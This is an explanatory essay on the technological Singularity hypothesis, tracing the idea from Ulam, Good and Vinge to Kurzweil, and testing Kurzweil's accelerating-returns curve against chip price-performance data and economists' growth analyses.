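# The technological Singularity: the case for and against a merger of human and machine intelligence

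## What the Singularity hypothesis claims and where it came from

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point when greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can follow or predict. Most accounts centre on a superintelligence, an intelligence far above the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books have made the idea widely known, also predicts that people will merge with their machines, joining human brains and computers into one thinking system. An interface might link the two, electronics might gradually replace brain tissue, or engineers might copy a whole mind into a computer.

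The name "Singularity" covers several different claims, some of which conflict. This is partly because each of the main writers took the idea from an earlier writer and changed it.

### How the idea took shape

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped lay the foundations of computing, died in 1957. In the memoir *John von Neumann* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology was advancing ever faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers treat this sentence as the origin of the term, but the link is weak. Ulam was summarizing the conversation, so it is unclear which of them chose the word, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines.

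The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced machines into the hypothesis. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and a runaway process would follow, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Kurzweil, among others, quotes the passage without that condition. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and he expected it to use vast artificial neural circuitry. In his scheme, people would have little to do after the first machine, because machines would design all the later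 ones.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion in *Mind Children* (1988) by extrapolating the progress of computers and robots. He also described moving human minds into machines, which would let people take part in the change.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist at San Diego State University, brought the word and the idea together. In *Technological Singularity*, an essay he presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge (1993) quoted both Ulam and Good and contrasted them. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of superhuman minds essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He also argued that if the Singularity could happen, it would, because every advance in automation brings such an economic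 or military advantage that a government which banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

Kurzweil took up the idea in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He based his case on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution and technology speed up exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next.

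### Three claims that share the name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg listed nine meanings of the word "singularity". One of them, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, is nearly the opposite of what most believers expect. Sandberg found three main groupings, which match the three schools of thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had described in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation he founded. Yudkowsky gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

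Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technology feeds on itself, so the next fifty years will bring far more change than the last fifty. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, that forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's school concerns the limits of prediction. It holds that human brains have produced all the technology in history, so once something smarter does the work, the future will be fundamentally different from anything people know. Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors were the first to run into this limit, which he called "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky named the school the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer cannot see. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can predict anything after superhuman intelligence appears, because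 predicting what a mind will do takes a mind at least as good, just as predicting the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, takes someone who plays chess as well as it does.

The intelligence explosion is Good's school of thought. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. According to the strong claim, this loop is like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress begins to run at the speed of circuits instead of neurons.

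The core claims support one another. Cheaper computing makes smarter-than-human AI more likely, such an AI could speed up its own development, and the outcome would be hard to foresee. The strong claims conflict when someone tries to predict the world of 2099 by extending today's trend in computing past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody can know what that world will be like. If the strong version of the explosion is right, progress will by then be far ahead of the old trend. Kurzweil does forecast past that point in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, where he predicted that by 2100 the machine part of our minds will surpass the unaided human intellect by a factor of "trillions of trillions".

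Kurzweil's answer to Vinge is that seeing past an event horizon is difficult but not impossible, as he wrote in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly. Elsewhere he pointed out that physicists draw sound conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. This is a fair reply to the strong claim that nothing past the Singularity can be foreseen. A spectator who could not predict Deep Blue's individual moves could still predict that it would win. Vinge himself did not hold strictly to that claim, and he went on to guess at what might follow the Singularity, including minds that copy, merge and divide parts of themselves. But Kurzweil's reply supports only broad predictions, not figures such as "trillions of trillions". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he conceded that we cannot say with confidence what life after the Singularity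 will be like.

He concedes less on the conflict with the intelligence explosion, arguing in *The Six Epochs* that his formula for acceleration predicts machines that redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles, because human engineers alone could not sustain the pace. He may be right, but past data cannot show it, because no machine in that data was redesigning itself without human help. Sandberg argues more generally that historical statistics can bear on the claim of long-run acceleration but probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. Evidence for one meaning of "Singularity" therefore gives little support to the others.

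### Vinge's four routes

Vinge thought technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence in four ways:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
- Interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users would reasonably count as superhumanly intelligent.
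- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

People are part of the resulting intelligence in every case except the free-standing computer. Networks and interfaces come closest to a merger because they combine people with computers, while biology could raise human intelligence without a computer.

Vinge grouped the networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification. The term now covers any use of tools, networks, implants or biology to raise human intelligence, as opposed to building a separate AI. He thought this was very likely an easier route than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, and that building on a working mind ought to be simpler than understanding it and then constructing another. He added that the process was already well under way, though no one called it that. A person with a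 doctorate and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. His proposed projects included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers. He saw the Internet as progressing faster than anything else on his list.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but decided that it might not be. Amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly. A creature built from scratch might be kinder. Even so, when Vinge asked what people should wish for if they could tailor the Singularity, he answered that humans should become their own successors.

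### Kurzweil's addition

Kurzweil predicts what Vinge wished for. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the information processing of the one before: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the cosmos. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. After the Singularity, according to *The Six Epochs*, there will be "no distinction" between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality.

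The reasoning is partly arithmetical. Kurzweil expected billions of microscopic robots in the brain's capillaries to add machine intelligence to biological intelligence. His 2024 book predicts that people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to computers in the cloud. Either way, biological intelligence has an effectively fixed capacity, while the machine part at least doubles in power every year. A machine part that began at a thousandth of the brain's capacity would match it in about ten years and exceed it a thousandfold in twenty. Most of the combined mind would then be machine.

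A second strand is a definition of "human". Kurzweil wrote that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will descend from human civilisation, and what makes us human is the drive to reach beyond our limits. Someone could accept all his engineering forecasts and still say that an almost entirely electronic mind has replaced a human being rather than extended one, a disagreement that measuring computing power can't settle.

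Kurzweil has also changed the merger's place in his definition of the Singularity. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) called the intimate merger of people and technology "just the precursor". The Singularity would come later, when self-improving machine intelligence made progress too fast for unenhanced humans to follow. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, the merger, with its millionfold expansion of the mind, is "what I mean by the Singularity". A reviewer, in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, noted that this is far from the common usage, in which the Singularity is the moment when AI can direct its own growth. The newer definition also lets Kurzweil soften Vinge's claim that the Singularity is a wall we cannot see past. He argues that our present minds cannot comprehend the change, but that people will improve their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens. This argument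 applies only to those who merge, and only if the merger keeps pace with the machines.

### Four shapes of growth

Much of the argument over the Singularity is about the shape of a growth curve. People commonly call almost any fast growth "exponential", which hides large differences. Suppose some capability, such as the computing power a dollar buys, rises from 1 today to 2 in ten years. All four curves in the table fit those two values.

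| Year | Logistic (ceiling of 100) | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 7.7 | 8 | 128 | – |
| 50 | 25 | 32 | 2.1 billion | – |
| 100 | 92 | 1,024 | a number of 308 digits | – |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, here ten years, so after *t* years the value is 2^(t/10). Kurzweil uses the example of a lake where the lily pads keep doubling to show how people misjudge such growth. The owner sees pads on less than one per cent of the water and goes on holiday; seven doublings later they cover all of it.

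In double exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks exponentially. The table has one doubling in the first decade, two in the second and four in the third. Kurzweil gave a real example in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*. Computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was doubling every year by the time he wrote.

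Hyperbolic growth is the only one of the four that reaches infinity at a finite date. Its doubling time halves with each doubling instead of with each decade. If the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five and the next two and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … adds up to 20. The formula is 20/(20 − t), where the denominator reaches zero at year 20. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. World population followed this kind of curve well enough for several researchers to fit one to it, but it stopped following the curve around 1970.

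The logistic curve, or S-curve, begins almost exactly like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. In the table, the two differ by four per cent after thirty years, which is less than the error in most measurements of technology. The logistic curve keeps accelerating until about year 65, when it reaches half its ceiling, and then slows.

Sandberg shows that a small change in a model's assumptions about feedback can decide whether it contains a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which the growing quantity becomes infinite. Suppose knowledge *X* grows at the rate *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and *X* stays finite. If φ is above 1, *X* reaches infinity at a finite date. Double exponential growth, which falls between these two cases, arises when the rate is *X* multiplied by (1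 + log *X*). *X* still stays finite then, but squaring the logarithm makes it reach infinity at a finite date.

Hardly anyone believes that progress will literally become infinite. Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite and that he uses the word as a metaphor, so the physical impossibility of infinite growth is no objection to him. Sandberg adds that an infinity in a model usually marks the point where the model stops applying, as in theories of gravity, and that the model may still describe the years before that point well. But finite growth leaves Kurzweil with a difficulty. No date on an exponential or double exponential curve is mathematically special, so he has to place the Singularity by comparing the curve with something else, such as the fastest pace an unaided human can keep up with.

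### What a believer in the merger must accept

Good expected an intelligence explosion with no merger in it, and Vinge thought a Singularity could come through AI alone. The future that Kurzweil describes asks for more. A person who believes in it has to accept all of these claims, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the next:

- Computing will go on getting cheaper at an exponential pace or faster, and cheaper computing will turn into greater intelligence.
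- This acceleration continues a pattern that runs through biological evolution and human history, so it will outlast any particular technology.
- AI systems that match human engineers will improve themselves, and one another, quickly enough to leave unaided people behind.
- Engineers will be able to connect brains and computers so closely that the two think as one system, and will manage it before the machines have gone too far ahead for human brains to matter.
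- The merged mind will be conscious, and will be the same person who entered the merger.
- All of this will happen within a few decades, by about 2045 on Kurzweil's reckoning.

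## The argument from accelerating growth in computing

Believers in the merger must accept that computing will keep getting cheaper at an exponential pace or faster, and this claim has more data behind it than the others they rely on. Kurzweil regards the trend as one case of the law of accelerating returns, in which each stage supplies tools for the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) also argues that people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, which adds a second layer of growth. It further argues that any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limit, and then a new method takes over.

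Kurzweil's main evidence was a graph of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. For each one he plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking, which is why he calls the growth double exponential.

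### The equations

Kurzweil expressed this explanation mathematically in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In his notation, *V* is computing power per unit of cost, *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, *t* is time, and *c*₁ to *c*₄ are constants.

He starts with two assumptions. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *c*₁*W*. Computers also help people to learn, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, or d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Combining the two gives

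d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, with the solution *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*).

This is ordinary exponential growth. To get the shrinking doubling time in his data, Kurzweil adds the resources that society devotes to computing, *N*, and assumes that they grow exponentially too: *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*). Knowledge now grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, so

d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*.

The growth rate of knowledge used to be a constant. Now it rises exponentially along with spending, and the solution is a double exponential, with one exponential inside the exponent of another:

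*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)e^(*c*₄*t*)].

Kurzweil also considers stronger feedback, of the form d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a* with *a* above 1. Then *W* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*)^(1/(*a*−1)), which becomes infinite at the date *T*. He rejects this hyperbolic growth, arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy and that the trends so far match a double exponential. He prefers to add a slower-growing term, *W* log *W*, which he justifies by comparing knowledge to a network. When the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double, so he takes the total value of a network of *n* users to be proportional to *n* log *n*.

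The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in direct proportion to computing power, which sets *a* at 1. If *a* were one half, four times the knowledge would only double the pace of discovery. Knowledge would then grow as the square of time, far slower than any exponential. Exponentially growing spending would restore only ordinary exponential growth, and only while spending kept growing.

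Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed will together quadruple it. This is true of innovations already found, but the next one may still be harder to find. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2015) names the lack of diminishing returns to inventive effort in models of explosive growth as one reason economists have not taken them seriously.

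Kurzweil's own data point to diminishing returns. He fitted this curve to the twentieth-century machines, where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

*S* = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

On this curve, the growth rate of computing power rises 3.4-fold in a century. His equations make the growth rate proportional to spending, so spending on computing should also have risen 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. But the industry hardly existed in 1900, and by his own account spending had reached about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, a far larger increase than the equations imply. The equations therefore do not explain the twentieth-century data, although a double exponential may still describe them.

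### How much computing a brain does

To relate the curve to intelligence, Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing speed. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 2005 appendix uses 10^16, which he considers enough to reproduce the function of every brain region without copying its cells in detail. He estimates that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take 10^19 calculations per second, based on 10^11 neurons, 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 signals per second per connection and 10^3 calculations per signal.

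Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that first processes images. He estimated that a computer could do its work with 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, connections or energy use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. His figure may be too low, because he assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it can also anticipate motion and adapt to changes in light.

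Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reviewed estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain. He did so for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in floating-point operations per second. These are arithmetic operations, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. He most trusted the method of counting the signals between cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, then 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, a range that Carlsmith thinks could also cover learning.

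Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 falls near the top of that range, mainly because he assumes that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. Carlsmith assumes between 0.1 and 100.

Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output need far more computing than Moravec allowed, and scaling them up gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 operations per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match everything a brain can do, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent, and stressed that the science is far from settled.

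Kurzweil responds to this uncertainty by arguing that even a large error would move his dates by only a few years. On his curve, $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 and 10^19 in 2031, so underestimating the brain's computing capacity by a factor of a thousand would delay his dates by eight years. This argument depends on the curve being accurate.

### Checking the curve against real chips

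For 2023, the formula gives an exponent of 6.00 × 3.4^1.23 − 11.00, or about 16.0, which corresponds to the 10^16 calculations per second that Kurzweil equates with one human brain. For 2026, the exponent is about 17.0, so the speed that $1,000 buys should have risen tenfold in three years, to 10^17 calculations per second.

Any comparison with real hardware has to state the precision of the calculations, because a chip can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, accounts for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number. By its figures, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, cost about $26,000 in 2025 and had a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 4 × 10^13 operations per second for every $1,000.

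Newer chips provide more computing per dollar. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. For $1,000, that is about 9 × 10^13 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 1.8 × 10^14 at 8-bit. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025, about 570 times the 16-bit figure and 290 times the 8-bit one. Chips at the end of 2025 had reached the level the curve gives for 2016 or 2017.

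Most of the choices in this comparison favour Kurzweil. The speeds are theoretical peaks from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach, and the prices leave out the rest of the computer. In 2001 he said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed a kind of calculation suited to neural networks, at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind. Low-precision AI chips are the closest available product to what he described, so he cannot count that factor of 100 again.

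Two other adjustments narrow the gap but don't close it. His figures are in older dollars, which bought more, and correcting for inflation reduces the gap by less than a factor of two. Nvidia's high profit margins also raise the average price. But Google's TPU v6e, which Epoch AI counts at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, falls short of the curve by a factor of more than 200 at 16-bit precision.

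The gap between Kurzweil's curve and actual performance per dollar is also growing. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, while Kurzweil's curve now doubles in less than eleven months. At Epoch AI's rate, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second in about 2036 or 2037, rather than in 2023. Underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand would then make the forecast 17 years too early, instead of eight.

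The failure matters less to whether machines can match people. The table shows the cost, at the end of 2025, of enough AI chips to reach each estimate of the brain's computing power, assuming 16-bit precision and peak speed.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^15 | $11 to $11,000 |
| Carlsmith's count of signals | 10^13 to 10^17 | $110 to $1.1 million |
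| Kurzweil, function of each region | 10^16 | $110,000 |
| Neural-network models of the retina, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 | $110,000 to $1.1 billion |
| Kurzweil, details of every neuron | 10^19 | $110 million |

AI companies can afford most of these sums, so the price of raw computing is probably not stopping them from building a machine with a brain's capacity. The $1,000 price matters more to Kurzweil's prediction that billions of people will add machine intelligence to their own.

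Kurzweil accepts that computing capacity alone does not make a machine intelligent. In *The Singularity*, an interview with the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil (2001) called the software the more controversial part of his forecast. He expected engineers to learn it from the brain, because brain-scanning technology was also improving exponentially. Carlsmith describes the difficulty in terms of machine learning, which uses computing power and data to create software that nobody would know how to write directly. Training a system means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, trained on about 5 million games of Go. The resources needed to run a brain-sized system are therefore a poor guide to the resources needed to produce one.

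### An exponential has no knee

Advocates of the Singularity often describe the present as the "knee" of the curve, where slow growth becomes explosive. In his 2024 book, quoted in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, Kurzweil writes that the world has now reached "the steep part" of an exponential trend that began fifty years ago.

An exponential curve has no fixed knee, and the point where it appears to turn upwards depends on where the chart ends. If something doubles every ten years, a chart covering one century appears to turn upwards in the last few decades. On a chart covering two centuries, the turn appears near the end of the second, and the whole of the first looks almost flat. People at any date who extend the chart slightly beyond their own time will therefore see themselves at the knee.

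Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that, mathematically, there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". He can still argue that growth speeds up, because the doubling time of a double exponential keeps shrinking. On his fitted curve, however, it shrinks gradually, with no abrupt change in the 2040s. The doubling time is about 14 months in 2000, ten and a half in 2026, a little over eight in 2045, when he expects the Singularity, and four in 2100.

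Kurzweil therefore has to compare the curve with a fixed level. For example, he calculates that in about 2049, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for 10 billion human brains together. This kind of forecast works even if the curve has no knee, but he still has to give a reason to think that passing the level will change anything.

### Moore's law and the S-curve

The most familiar objection to the law of accelerating returns is that exponential growth always stops. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles many times in a tiny fraction of a second, then stops when it uses up its fuel or blows the fuel apart. He also argues that Kurzweil's forecast leads to an absurd result. If technological progress doubles in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5, the fifteenth doubling will take about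 eight hours. But doubling times that halve in this way produce hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil considers and rejects, so the chain reaction is the better argument.

In computing, the objection usually concerns Moore's law. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, now usually put at about two years. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, so this growth must eventually level off in an S-curve.

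Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, but he argued that exponential growth in computing would continue. The chip was only the fifth technology to sustain that growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each followed its own S-curve, and a successor took over each time, so overall growth remained exponential. He expected the sixth technology to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes. He also argued that an evolutionary process creates the resources for its own growth, because each stage supplies new tools and a changing market supplies new problems. In his view, the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain this growth for another century or two.

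The reply explains how growth could continue after one technology stops improving, and the four successful transitions so far are some evidence that it will. They do not guarantee that the next technology will be ready on time or improve as quickly. The argument is also hard to test when stated in general terms, because a believer can explain any slowdown as the flat top of one S-curve before the next begins. Kurzweil's fitted curve does not allow that explanation, because it gives a figure for every year.

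Epoch AI's data allow a test of Kurzweil's curve that doesn't depend on how one defines a calculation or a brain. Nvidia's 2025 chip, the GB300, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 chip, the P100, after adjusting for inflation and precision. Kurzweil's curve rises about 770-fold over the same nine years. The actual growth is still impressive, doubling every 1.7 years, so people who expected computing to stall were wrong. But Kurzweil had the doubling time at about one year by 2000 and still falling, and it has lengthened instead. *Scaling up* (2025), from Our World in Data, gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years for graphics processors in general.

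No new technology has replaced the chip, either. Robi Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the improvement to growing numbers of transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialized for AI, among other causes. Shorter number formats and circuits dedicated to the arithmetic of neural networks brought further gains. Some of these gains cannot be repeated for long, because designers who go from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit have few bits left to remove.

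A defender of Kurzweil could answer that hardware is now the wrong thing to measure. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Neil Thompson of MIT and his co-authors found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. Kurzweil's curve shows only a little more than a doubling each year. Better algorithms account for part of the drop in price, so software may be providing the gains that Kurzweil expected from a new kind of circuit. But cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers also contribute, and competition can't cut prices indefinitely. The study also measured the price of matching what some system had already achieved, whereas the Singularity depends on how quickly the best systems improve.

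### From cheap computing to economic growth

Kurzweil's appendix also claims that the exponentially growing power of technology makes the economy grow exponentially. His reason, given in the Edge interview, was that a product's value lies almost entirely in the knowledge that went into it. He said this share would be "basically 100 percent" for products and services by 2030. If so, the whole economy would eventually improve as fast as computing does.

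The Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) doubted this argument in *Singularity draft review*, a review of Kurzweil's book. He wrote that people whose lives centre on computers had seen very rapid change, but that progress elsewhere had become very slow. The average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and the book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. He also wrote that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

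Quiggin still took the exponential growth of computing seriously, and saw two ways it might affect everything else. Computers might keep doing mostly the same things, ever faster and at almost no cost. Their contribution to growth would then fall towards zero, because making something nearly free even cheaper adds little. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one activity after another, and each would then improve at the pace of computing. This had already happened in communications, where progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990, as broadband replaced modems.

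Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose the price of computing halves. With an elasticity of 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same. With an elasticity of 1.25, they buy about 2.4 times as much, so their spending rises by a fifth and computing takes a growing share of the economy. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks. Steady growth at the familiar rate of about 3 per cent requires an elasticity very close to 1, which Quiggin called a "knife-edge". He judged the true value to be a little above 1.

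He also suggested why it might stay near 1. Many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. Exponential growth in computing then produces only linear progress. On such problems, progress would be exponential only if computing grew double exponentially, which is why Kurzweil's second exponential is important.

Nordhaus derived tests from the same reasoning. He wrote that "the economy does not run on bits alone", since people need food and factories need energy and materials. He therefore asked how easily information can replace other things, both in what people buy and in how businesses produce it. In one simulation, he assumed that information technology improves by 10 per cent a year and that businesses can substitute it for labour fairly easily. Economic growth stayed modest for decades, then soared after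 about 70 years. Wages also rose enormously, although almost all income went to the owners of capital.

If the United States were on such a path, several statistics should be moving in a particular direction. Nordhaus checked seven of them, mostly using data that ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data showed | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | A very slight shift the other way | No |
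| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3 per cent a year on average since 1949, with a slight decline | No |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | A fall of 1.5 per cent a year in the 1990s, then 0.5 per cent | No |
| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | Slightly slower growth than output | No |
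| Information makes up a growing share of capital | Software, research and other intellectual property up from 2.8 per cent in 1960 to 6.4 per cent in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages rise faster and faster | 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s, then 1.1 per cent | No |

Even the two positive signs suggest that a singularity is a long way off. Nordhaus defined it as economic growth above 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in the version he published in a journal in 2021. These results count against Kurzweil's belief that almost everything of value is turning into information.

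Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that productivity was growing quickly but that official statistics missed it because so many digital services are free. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology, and that any gain they make from it shows up in their measured output. Consumers' purchases of the technology come to about 2.5 per cent of the economy. If the statistics understated progress there by 10 points a year, they would miss a quarter of a point of overall growth. (The working paper gives 0.025 points, a tenth of the correct figure.) That is far too little to hide a rise in growth towards 20 per cent.

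Nordhaus also cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that a decline in fundamental inventions may slow growth in the leading countries. Gordon also argues that statistics missed far more of the benefit from earlier inventions than they miss from computers. Nordhaus's own examples of such inventions include indoor plumbing, anaesthetics, electricity and antibiotics. If this is right, correcting the statistics would raise measured growth in the past as well as the present, and the acceleration might disappear.

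The tests are better evidence about the economy before 2015 than about its future. In Nordhaus's own simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades before it explodes, so ordinary growth in 2014 can't rule out an explosion later in the century. He dates the singularity by extending trends at their recent pace, although they would accelerate under the theory he is testing. His data also end before the AI boom of the 2020s. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes, so the tests do not address a Singularity in which AI systems speed up research.

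Quiggin saw little need to change his review when he reposted it in 2012, in *Singularity review repost*. In October 2026 he published it again as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle that puts superhuman AI, like fusion power, 20 years away. The subtitle is a joke about forecasts that never come true. The review was written before any of today's AI systems existed, and it contains no argument for that date or any other.

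His economic question has aged better. In November 2026 Quiggin introduced the review again, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, and applied the question to the companies now spending heavily on data centres. The price of using AI is falling fast and demand is rising fast, and the companies will recover their money only if demand rises fast enough. If superintelligent agents arrive, he wrote, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. Otherwise it may transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely as they are, in which case most of the investment will be lost. He found the second outcome a little more plausible, but thought nobody could yet be sure.

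## The chart of historical milestones and the charge of selective evidence

Kurzweil's argument depends on progress having accelerated since long before the computer. If progress has been speeding up since life began, through one mechanism after another, the acceleration is more likely to outlast the silicon chip. His main evidence is a chart of milestones, published in *The Singularity Is Near* as *Countdown to Singularity*. It plots the gaps between major events in biological and human history against how long ago the events happened.

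### How the chart works

Each point on the chart stands for an event. Its horizontal position shows how many years ago the event happened, and its height shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. The series starts with the origin of life and continues through cells with nuclei, the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared), reptiles, mammals, primates, upright walking, stone tools, speech and *Homo sapiens*. The later events are art, agriculture, writing, printing, the Industrial Revolution, the telephone, the computer and the personal computer.

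Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. On an ordinary axis one metre long and covering four billion years, all of written history would take up about a thousandth of a millimetre. Logarithmic axes can show both the origin of life and the telephone clearly on one page. The points then lie close to a straight line, from long gaps between milestones in the remote past to short gaps in recent times.

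Kurzweil (2006) explains the line with the law of accelerating returns. By his figures, the Cambrian explosion took ten million years, *Homo sapiens* evolved in a few hundred thousand, and the first technologies, such as fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands. The printing press took only a century to spread. Inventions lie on the same line as animals, so he concludes that technology continues biological evolution and its acceleration.

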